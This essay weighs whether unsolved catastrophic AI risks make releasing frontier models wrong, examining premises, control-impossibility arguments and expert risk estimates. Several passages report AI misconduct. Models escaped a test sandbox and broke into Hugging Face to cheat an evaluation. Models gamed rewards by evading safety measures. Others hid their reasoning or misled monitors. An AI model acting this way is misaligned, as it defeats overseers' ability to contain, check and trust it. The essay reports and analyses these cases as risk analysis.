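# Do Grave, Unsolved AI Risks Make It Wrong to Release State-of-the-Art Models?

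## The argument and its missing premises

A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build and sell access to frontier AI models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Many people who work on these models believe that more capable successors could cause a society-wide catastrophe, at worst human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Some critics conclude that it is wrong, even repugnant, for the companies to keep releasing better models. Others accept nearly everything the critics believe about the danger but reject that conclusion. This is a dispute in the ethics of risk, about when people may expose others to a chance of harm and how much it matters that the harm would come later and perhaps through someone else's acts.

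### An exchange on LessWrong

A short version of the dispute took place in mid-2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where people concerned about AI risk argue. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, his running thread of posts there, Mikhail Samin told the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that nobody at the company could point to a credible technical plan for controlling a generally superhuman model. He argued that if such a model understands its situation and can reason about the people training it, its makers get no practice runs, because the first real test already counts. He asked readers to imagine engineers introducing flight or nuclear technology this way, and added that AI developers do not even know what the parts of their machines are made of. He then appealed to "ordinary professional ethics", saying that people should not keep shipping state-of-the-art technology when their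 own colleagues, including the chief executive, give double-digit odds that it will cause human extinction.

One reader agreed with much of this and was, if anything, harsher than Samin about recklessness among Anthropic's staff. But the reader replied that even if AI will eventually pose grave risks that nobody now knows how to avert, and perhaps nobody ever will, it does not immediately follow that "it is repugnant to ship SOTA [state-of-the-art] tech". The reader wished Samin had spelled out the argument.

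That restatement is not quite what Samin wrote. It drops the double-digit odds, and with them the point that the people building the technology believe those odds themselves. It also hardens the conclusion, since Samin's sentence about shipping concerns what a professional should not do, and "repugnant" is the reader's word. So a bare argument and a fuller one are both in play. The bare one runs:

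1. Advanced AI will eventually pose grave risks that nobody at present knows how to avert.
2. Perhaps nobody will ever know how to avert them.
3. Therefore, it is repugnant to release state-of-the-art models.

An argument is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Such a situation is easy to describe here. Suppose the dangerous systems are fifty years away and depend on a design unrelated to today's. A company releases the best model of its day, which helps radiologists read scans, and the release brings the dangerous systems no closer. Lines 1 and 2 are true in this story, but nobody has done anything repugnant. The story may be nothing like the real world, but it still shows that lines 1 and 2 don't entail line 3 by themselves.

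Medicine offers a more realistic parallel. Surgeons operated for centuries without knowing how to prevent the infections that killed many of their patients, and before germ theory they had little reason to expect that anyone would find out. Few people think that this alone made surgery wrong. A patient with a gangrenous leg faced worse odds without it. Smallpox inoculation, which deliberately infected people with what doctors hoped would be a mild case, is harder to judge because of who bore the risk. It killed some of the people who took it, and they could infect neighbours who had agreed to nothing, which is partly why some American colonies restricted it by law. Lines 1 and 2 include nothing about who bears the risk. Critics of AI companies will answer, correctly, that no surgeon ever put the whole species in danger. But that objection depends on the scale of the harm, so they need a premise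 about how much harm, at what odds, is too much.

Adding the premise "if 1 and 2 are true, then 3 is true" would make the argument valid, but it would be useless because that conditional is what the reader denied. A missing premise is useful only if people can examine it separately.

Samin's fuller argument improves on the bare one by including a moral rule from professional ethics. Its weak point is his objection to shipping state-of-the-art technology when colleagues think "that tech" may cause extinction, because the phrase covers both the model on sale today and the superhuman model to which the odds apply. An aircraft maker's engineers might be content with the plane now in service but believe that the supersonic model planned for the 2040s will probably break up in the air. Professional ethics forbids the company to sell the supersonic plane, but does not obviously forbid it to sell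 the current one unless those sales will bring about the supersonic plane, or nobody can tell at what point in the series of designs the planes become deadly. Either claim might well be true of AI, but Samin's rule includes neither.

### What "shipping" covers

At least four different acts go by the name of shipping, and they expose people to different things.

Training produces the model. Internal deployment is a company's own use of the model, for instance to write code or help build the next model, whether or not outsiders can use it. Release means giving people outside the company access, either hosted or open-weight. In a hosted release, the model stays on servers the company controls, so the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with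 enough hardware can then run or alter the model, and the company cannot recall it.

A company can train a model and use it internally for years without releasing it. If the danger comes from the existence of a very capable system, or from its use to build an even more capable one, halting releases might not reduce the danger. A company could also release an old, harmless model without adding to the danger.

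The distinction matters because the best-known critics of 2026 mostly object to the development of AI rather than its release. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported his charge that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and he said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful. His charge would apply equally to a company that withdrew every product but kept racing in private. A day later Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

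The computer scientist Cal Newport responds to the same resignation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and his target is narrower still. He quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This is Samin's premise, stated by a senior employee. Newport wants companies to stop developing one class of agents (programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out), but he does not conclude that they should stop releasing models. The agents that worry him have hacking tools and few checks on their actions, use models whose guardrails somebody has removed, and run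 for days without supervision. The coding agents that millions of developers use every day do not alarm him, and someone could share all of his anger without objecting to most of what the companies sell. He also doubts that the agents he opposes can become superintelligent on their own, so his condemnation rests on harms well short of extinction.

In another post in his thread, Samin comes closer to linking the parts of the argument. He writes that Anthropic's participation in the race "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". This is the kind of causal claim that the bare argument lacks, but he gives little support for it, and "participation" includes training and internal deployment as well as release. He also tells staff not to do work that advances capabilities, and says he has no strong view about alignment work at the company.

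### Six premises

A critic who argues from the danger of future AI to the conclusion that releasing today's models is repugnant needs something like the following claims.

1. The catastrophe is probable enough to count, and not merely possible.
2. Releasing today's models adds to the risk.
3. It is not enough for a company to release models now and stop later, before the dangerous systems arrive.
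4. The added risk is either (a) too great for the benefits to outweigh, or (b) wrong to impose on people who have not consented to it, even if the benefits are large.
5. The likelihood that others will build the dangerous systems anyway does not justify the release.
6. The wrong is of a kind that merits revulsion.

The claim that catastrophe is probable is different from the claim that release makes it more probable, though readers easily confuse the two. Write *p* for the probability of catastrophe if a company releases its next model, and *q* for the probability if it holds the model back. The release adds *p* − *q* to the risk, but the odds that AI researchers quote are estimates of something like *p*. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that *p* is 15%. If *q* is 14.9%, the release adds a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is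 eight million deaths in expectation (the number of deaths multiplied by the added probability). If *q* is 15.1%, because the company's safety research needs the revenue or because a less careful rival would take its customers, the release lowers the risk by the same amount. Since a *p* of 15% is compatible with either case, quoting ever higher odds from ever more senior employees does not settle whether a particular release makes things worse, although higher odds do make it more serious to be wrong about that.

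To show that release is impermissible, meaning morally wrong all things considered, a critic needs all of the first five premises. The fourth contains two alternative claims, one about outweighed benefits and one about consent. A critic needs only one of these but can hold both.

The critic's choice between these alternatives affects how strong the other premises must be. Someone who weighs costs and benefits must already take rivals into account, because the results of holding back depend on what rivals do next. The premise that others will build the systems anyway is therefore part of that calculation. Someone who objects to the lack of consent can rely on a lower probability of catastrophe and treat the rivals' conduct as an excuse that may or may not succeed, but must explain why imposing a small risk on strangers is wrong here when driving to work, which also imposes one, is not. A critic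 can also drop the premise that release adds to the risk, by holding that taking part in a deadly enterprise is wrong even when one's own part makes no difference. Some participants in the LessWrong thread leaned that way when they argued for a flat rule against racing towards extinction. This approach replaces the dropped premise with one about complicity that is at least as contentious.

The premise about revulsion is needed only to support the word "repugnant". Calling an act repugnant means judging that it deserves moral revulsion, and that judgement also reflects on the people who did it. Impermissible acts often don't deserve revulsion. If a doctor misreads the evidence despite honest, careful effort and prescribes the wrong dose, she has done something wrong, but hardly anyone would recoil from her. The beliefs of the companies' own staff matter most for this premise. Hubinger's 10%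 estimate makes it hard for his employer to plead ignorance, even though it doesn't make a model more dangerous.

### How people fill the gap, or decline to

Joe Carlsmith is the clearest case of someone who accepts the danger but rejects the conclusion. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* describes him as an Oxford-trained philosopher now working on the constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the model's intended character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was taking the job. He gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. He thinks that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important role in it, that no company has an adequate plan, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also doesn't think the medical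 and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence. But he writes that none of this amounts to the view that Anthropic should "unilaterally shut down" in the world as it is.

Carlsmith's reasons address particular premises in the list. He grants that Anthropic makes the race somewhat worse, but thinks the company does more good than harm, for example by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway, and he accepts it with qualifications. He also believes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Carlsmith and a critic like Samin therefore disagree mainly about Anthropic's net effect, how its rivals will behave, and whether anyone will keep a promise to stop later, and hardly at all about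 whether the danger is real.

Carlsmith's beliefs seem consistent, though a critic may object that if no company should be in this position, Anthropic should get out of it. His claim that no company should be in this position is about what a well-run world would allow, and someone can think the law should forbid something to everyone without thinking that each person must stop before the law is passed. Whether that view is respectable when lives are at stake is a fair question. Carlsmith was also joining Anthropic and accepting its equity, a conflict of interest he discusses at some length, so readers have reason to discount his estimate of the company's net effect. His motives don't affect the logic, however. If a consistent set of beliefs can include an argument's premises and the denial of its conclusion, the argument is invalid. Carlsmith rejects the demand that Anthropic shut down, but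 he might accept the smaller demand that it stop releasing models, which it could do without shutting down.

The case for a worldwide ban has the same gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and reduces its central claim to "building it causes catastrophe". The paper suggests that this may be only part of what the decision to stop requires, which is the claim that a nation should decommission its whole system for developing frontier AI, now, and through an international treaty. The central claim covers neither the timing nor the treaty. A treaty text quoted in the paper does give a reason for acting now. Because nobody is sure when further progress would produce superintelligence, the parties must also give up activities that materially advance towards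 it. This fills the gap better than Samin's comparison with aviation, because it explains why a harmless model might matter, since it could be the last harmless one and nobody would know. The clause leaves open whether selling access to a finished model counts as a material advance.

There is no established answer to how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two relevant problems as unsolved: how to define criteria for acceptable risk that connect meaningfully with actual harms, and how to weigh competing aims in deployment decisions when uncertainty is high. It classes both as places where frontier AI fits badly with traditional risk management or challenges it. This is a problem for Samin's appeal to what any safety-critical profession would do, because the established professions have no ready-made threshold for AI developers to adopt. But the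 lack of a threshold doesn't give companies permission to release their models, just as the lack of an agreed airworthiness standard wouldn't give an airline permission to sell tickets.

Another way to deal with the gap is to shift the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may be of uncertain or even negative long-term value to a species that has it, and that people who deliberately create new generally intelligent systems therefore owe a justification beyond "we can, therefore we should". Someone in the LessWrong thread had argued more crudely that when people are endangering your family, it is not your job to identify the precise points of disagreement for them. People may be entitled to try to stop something before they can state exactly why it is wrong. But shifting the burden of proof does not make the argument valid. It determines which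 side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which matters a great deal here because there is little evidence to go on. The paper's demand also applies to those who would create artificial general intelligence, so it covers the sale of today's models only if releasing them helps to create it. And a rule that companies must hold back until they have proved their case assumes that nothing is lost by waiting, which is false if the models on sale are doing people some good in the meantime.

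## Unsolved risks and unavoidable risks

Critics of release start from how dangerous future AI will be, but they can mean several things by that. Someone might claim that a catastrophe is:

- possible, meaning that it could happen;
- probable, meaning that the odds are high enough to count;
- unsolved, meaning that no known method reliably averts it at present;
- unavoidable, meaning that no method could avert it if somebody built the dangerous system.

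Whether we know how to prevent a harm is a separate question from how likely it is. A measles outbreak in an unvaccinated school is probable, but doctors know how to prevent it. Nobody could deflect a large asteroid with a month's notice, but the chance that one will arrive next month is tiny.

The mere possibility of a disaster justifies little more than paying attention to it. According to the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, even a remote chance of extinction deserves study. But a mere possibility isn't enough reason for a company to stop, because stopping could also end in catastrophe, for instance if a better model would have helped contain a pandemic. Choosing between stopping and continuing requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each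 is to end in catastrophe.

An unsolved risk is a reason to wait, and waiting reduces the risk much more if developers are willing not to build when the research fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a system today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that ten years of research has a 60% chance of finding a method that cuts this to 1%. If developers wait ten years and then build with or without the method, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%. If they build only with the method, it is 0.6 × 1%, or 0.6%.

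If the risk is unavoidable, the research can't succeed, and the chance is still 20% when the system is built after a ten-year wait. The only benefit of the delay is ten more years of life. Anyone who finds a 20% chance intolerable should then want the system never to be built.

"Unavoidable" also has an everyday sense that would defeat the critic's argument. If a catastrophe would happen whatever anyone did, then *p* equals *q*. Holding a model back would not change the odds, so the prospect of catastrophe would give no reason to stop. A critic who says that humanity is doomed and that companies must therefore stop has to mean that humanity is doomed unless they stop.

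### "Perhaps never" is weaker than "never"

The bare argument is that we may never know how to avert the danger or, as the LessWrong reader put it, that it is "not obvious" we ever will. That describes how the problem looks today, and it would still be true of today if somebody found the solution next spring.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that he always uses "impossible" to mean "I can't see any way to do that", not that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem of controlling AI was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time. He said he would feel very relaxed with 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. Someone can therefore expect disaster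 without believing that control is impossible, if they expect the AI system to arrive long before a method for controlling it. Yampolskiy also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that early failures are weak evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility.

Much of the alarm about AI rests on this weaker claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who expect extinction as making a conditional prediction that humanity will be unable to keep control if someone develops superintelligence before anyone solves alignment. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls it an open research question whether an AI system capable of resisting can be corrigible, that is, disposed to cooperate when people correct it or shut it down.

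### The argument that control is impossible

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good.

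Explicit control fails, he argues, because a person can give the order "Disobey!", and the machine then disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Delegated control fails because the machine is in charge. Even if it acts on what a wiser and much-changed humanity would want, it serves people who don't exist yet, perhaps at the expense of those who do. The two intermediate kinds trade some safety for some control. He concludes that no arrangement guarantees both.

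He supports this with results from other fields, including a theorem in control theory that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. People can't model a mind far beyond their own, he argues, and a machine that could would itself need controlling, which starts a regress. He also says that partial safety does not exist where existential harm is concerned, and that anyone who thinks the problem solvable has to prove it. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his later book, says that nobody should develop AI without such proof.

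The contradictory order "Disobey!" shows only that no agent can carry out every order someone can phrase. This is equally true of a soldier, and being unable to obey such an order wouldn't mean the soldier was out of control. People mainly want a powerful AI not to kill them and to let them switch it off, and the order doesn't show that an AI can't do both.

The demand for 100% matters more. Haider, who also argues that containment is impossible, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. That is probably unattainable, but airliners don't meet the standard either. Yampolskiy replies that an airline can learn from a crash, whereas extinction allows no second attempt, and a superintelligence must stay safe for as long as it exists. The arithmetic partly supports him. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over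 a thousand years, and it approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total for all time stays below 2%. Even without perfect control, then, disaster is not certain, and its likelihood depends on how quickly safety improves. Yampolskiy concedes something similar when he writes that a system balanced between capability and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that partial safety does not exist.

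*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, makes a more technical argument. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program creates a program that does harm exactly when the original stops. A procedure that could always identify harmful programs could therefore also identify those that stop. Since that is impossible, no procedure can always identify harmful programs, and a superintelligence might run any program at all.

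The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge answered this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers need to know about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also formally verified an operating system, and they could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Fox also disputes the original result and finds that the theorem behind it does not in general settle whether a machine has a given trait.

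This answers the claim of impossibility, but it shouldn't make anyone much more comfortable about the models companies now build. CSER recommends writing code that is easier to verify, but nobody writes the most important part of a frontier model, its weights. Training sets them, and developers then test the resulting model. CSER also grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when their behavior is predictable in principle.

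Newer impossibility claims have a similar weakness. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that safe policies (rules for choosing actions) have measure zero among all possible policies. Roughly, someone who picked a policy at random would almost certainly pick an unsafe one. But developers don't choose policies at random, and a set with measure zero can be easy to choose from on purpose. Whole numbers, for example, have measure zero on the number line. The paper also claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, though it may still be feasible in the cases that come up.

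These arguments don't rule out a controllable superintelligence, but the objections to them don't show that anyone will find one. If Yampolskiy is right, no one should ever build superintelligence, but he accepts that people can make narrow AI systems safe. Even a proof that superintelligence can't be controlled would therefore leave open whether a company may sell its current models. Christiano points out that such a proof could be useful because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build superintelligence.

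### The record in 2026

It is easier to check whether the risk is unsolved, and an incident in July 2026 is evidence. Two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

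A leading developer failed to keep the models it was testing inside the limits it had set, which supports the claim that the risk is unsolved. The failure is much weaker evidence on whether better isolation would work, and the harm was far from catastrophic.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on debates inside the two companies, drawing on accounts from more than two dozen people. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain in internal tests. These concerns had led to arguments about whether to keep future models for internal deployment and whether to train new ones at all.

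Her sources described two technical problems. The first arises from reinforcement learning, in which developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward without doing the task properly, sometimes by evading safety measures. The second problem affects a method of catching such behaviour. Models have often written out their reasoning before acting, so that people or other programs could check it for signs of trouble. The most advanced internal models show less of this reasoning, and the sources said that some had hidden it altogether or produced misleading accounts for the monitors. If that is right, a safety method that worked on earlier models is becoming less reliable, which is worse than slow progress on a new method.

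The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter about safety. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training. The companies didn't contest the main point in their replies. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". In September Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Much like Yudkowsky, he was complaining about a lack of time, which makes sense only if more time would help.

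### What the experts' odds measure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study in which 272 AI experts estimated how likely 24 AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm in the five years to late 2030. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest-rated risk was that AI systems would have dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves, which could do mass harm through misuse, accident or misaligned goals. The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from this risk was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9%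 to 26.4%.

The study's definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial loss, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The 21.5% therefore isn't comparable to Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

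The panel also assessed a scenario in which people take pragmatic measures against the risks. The experts still put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10%, but they expected the measures to make the harms less severe. So they regarded the risk as partly reducible, and neither solved nor unavoidable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to this way of arguing in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but people who forecast extinction from AI have no comparable past cases and no tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these forecasts are therefore guesses, and that experts who build AI have no special knowledge that makes their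 guesses better than anyone else's. Saeri and colleagues concede part of this by describing their figures as summaries of what experts believe rather than real-world frequencies. The spread of opinion also supports the objection. Yampolskiy quotes one writer who puts the chance of successful alignment at 80% and another who gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem in twenty years.

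But the objection applies to low estimates too. Someone who calls the chance of catastrophe negligible has no more past cases to draw on than Hubinger does. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reason to distrust any precise figure, but that doesn't show the risk is small.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks the danger is overstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the premises of arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. According to that analysis, LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and expects those assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. He also argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that new techniques spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He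 therefore thinks developers can deal with the dangers gradually as they build.

Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The Hugging Face intrusion fits LeCun's view fairly well, because people discovered it and responded. But his defence depends on assistants that stay loyal to their users while becoming as capable as the attackers, and employees at the companies that would build those assistants now doubt that they can control their strongest models.

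### Knowing a risk without knowing its odds

If nobody can defend a number for the risk, it is unclear in what sense the risk is "known". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic AI risks are still not sufficiently understood. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether people can know anything about how a superintelligence would behave. Some opponents of the whole debate conclude that ethics should deal with the smaller problems of existing AI.

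Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe the way a casino calculates the odds of a bet. But people can know that a safeguard is missing without knowing how likely they are to need it. A fire inspector who finds a theatre's only exit chained shut knows that the audience couldn't escape a fire, even if experts' estimates of the chance of one that night differ tenfold. Similarly, AI companies' employees are well placed to know whether their methods of containment and monitoring work, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they have no special insight into the odds of extinction. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus, as Tom's Hardware (2026) notes in *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. This is weak evidence about probability, because lawyers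 put all sorts of remote possibilities into a prospectus.

The theatre comparison helps critics only up to a point. The inspector knows that the missing exit could matter because theatres have burned down before. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and the argument from escaped test agents to human extinction still depends on forecasts.

Disagreement about the odds also matters less than it seems to when every serious estimate is on the same side of the tolerable level. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% can agree that it is too high if neither would accept 1%. So a critic needs to show only that nobody has good grounds for putting the chance below the tolerable level, and doesn't have to defend Hubinger's number or any other. A defender can reply that the tolerable level is higher than critics think. But a defender who replies that the chance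 is negligible would need the kind of knowledge about the odds that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has.

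## What releasing a model today adds to later danger

Critics are alarmed by odds that mostly concern a system nobody has built yet, so they have to explain why releasing a model this month would make the chance of catastrophe with the release, *p*, higher than the chance without it, *q*. For example, people could use the released model to do serious harm, or sales could pay for stronger successors. Rivals could also learn from the release what works, or hurry for fear of falling behind. A company can undo some of these effects later but not others, and some would continue even if it never released anything.

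### When the released model is the danger

Releasing a model adds to danger most directly if the model itself can do the damage, for instance by helping a terrorist plan a biological attack. This danger doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, and a company can look for it by testing the model before release. In January 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The post mainly argues that testing before release is not enough, but it accepts that such testing prevents many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

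There is little evidence that the models of mid-2025 were dangerous on this scale. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against mistaking this for evidence of safety. A month later, AI Frontiers' commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) went further, claiming that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim no longer seems true, at least for hacking. Within a year, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without being told to attack it, so a criminal who did ask for such an attack could presumably get useful help from equally strong models with their safeguards off.

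But releasing even a dangerous model may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from a textbook or a rival's model, one more model that supplies them changes little. AI Frontiers uses this comparison and finds little evidence that open models materially raise catastrophic risk above the baseline, partly because others can still stop an attacker, such as banks that block payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. This is the right way to estimate *p* − *q* for a single release, since nobody should blame a company for danger that would exist anyway.

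Each release can raise the level of risk against which the next one is compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.05 percentage points compared with the other company's latest. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, but after twenty releases the chance is a full percentage point higher than when they started. Critics object to companies continuing to release models, so the fair comparison is with a world in which they had stopped.

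### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a hosted model, but open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A user can also remove the safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Fine-tuning sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss this. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used one anyway.

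A developer that publishes weights has to consider what anyone will be able to do with them for years, which tests on the day of release can't show. Suppose somebody discovers a year later that a cheap add-on makes the model twice as good at hacking. The company could respond if it hosted the model, but could only warn people if it had published the weights.

Open-weight models also limit how much companies can achieve by being cautious with their hosted models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and they thought the gap had narrowed since. That estimate is old for this field, but if the lag is still roughly a year, people will probably be able to get whatever a hosted model refuses to help with from a downloadable one about a year later. The refusal would then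 be useful mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare.

Some developers have released open models that are deliberately weaker than their best. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS two days before releasing GPT-5, its stronger hosted model. AI Frontiers objects that this pattern leaves everyone renting the best models from a handful of companies. Özcan and colleagues instead propose tiers in which a model's openness depends on how well its developer has demonstrated that it is safe.

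Withdrawing a hosted model stops customers from misusing it, but the company keeps the money it earned from the release, and rivals keep what they learned from it. So if the main worry is that releasing a model today speeds up the development of a dangerous one later, a hosted release is nearly as irreversible as an open one.

### Money for stronger successors

Selling access to models brings in a lot of money. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Its biggest expense is computing power, for both training models and running them for customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In those three months it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, by the figures in PYMNTS's *Anthropic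 Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, so sales more than covered its computing costs, including training.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is more than 25 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at $35 billion. The products already on sale seem unlikely to pay for that, so the company must expect to sell far more, presumably by making better models.

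Some evidence suggests that the money makes models more capable. OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, improved much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

The argument that sales lead to stronger models looks sound overall, but it's much harder to say how much one release contributes. At the end of June, Anthropic still held about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, as thezvi notes. It could hold back its next model and go on training for a good while, still earning money from its older models. Releasing a model also has a small effect in the opposite direction, because chips that are answering customers' questions aren't training anything. A company that withdrew its products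 but kept its chips could use them all to train its next model.

Investors would eventually object, because they provided the money expecting sales. Critics therefore have a stronger case that selling models in general pays for the dangerous ones than that any single release does. That case is weaker for Google and Meta, which can pay for AI research with advertising revenue.

### What rivals learn, and why they hurry

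A release can show other companies that an idea works. One participant in the LessWrong thread gave the example of o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The participant argued that many researchers had already been experimenting with the idea but put vast resources into it only after OpenAI had shown a working product. In January 2025, about four months after the first version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1. The timing is evidence of imitation but not proof, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea. And rivals would have learned much of what they needed from o1's test results even if OpenAI had never sold access to the model.

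Events in 2026 support that last point. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Every rival now has reason to think that such a model is possible. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives internal measurements of the company's pretraining progress. He conceded that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Neither disclosure involved releasing a model. A release mostly gives rivals more detail. They can put millions of questions to a hosted model and train their own models on its answers, and with open weights they can also examine the model's internals.

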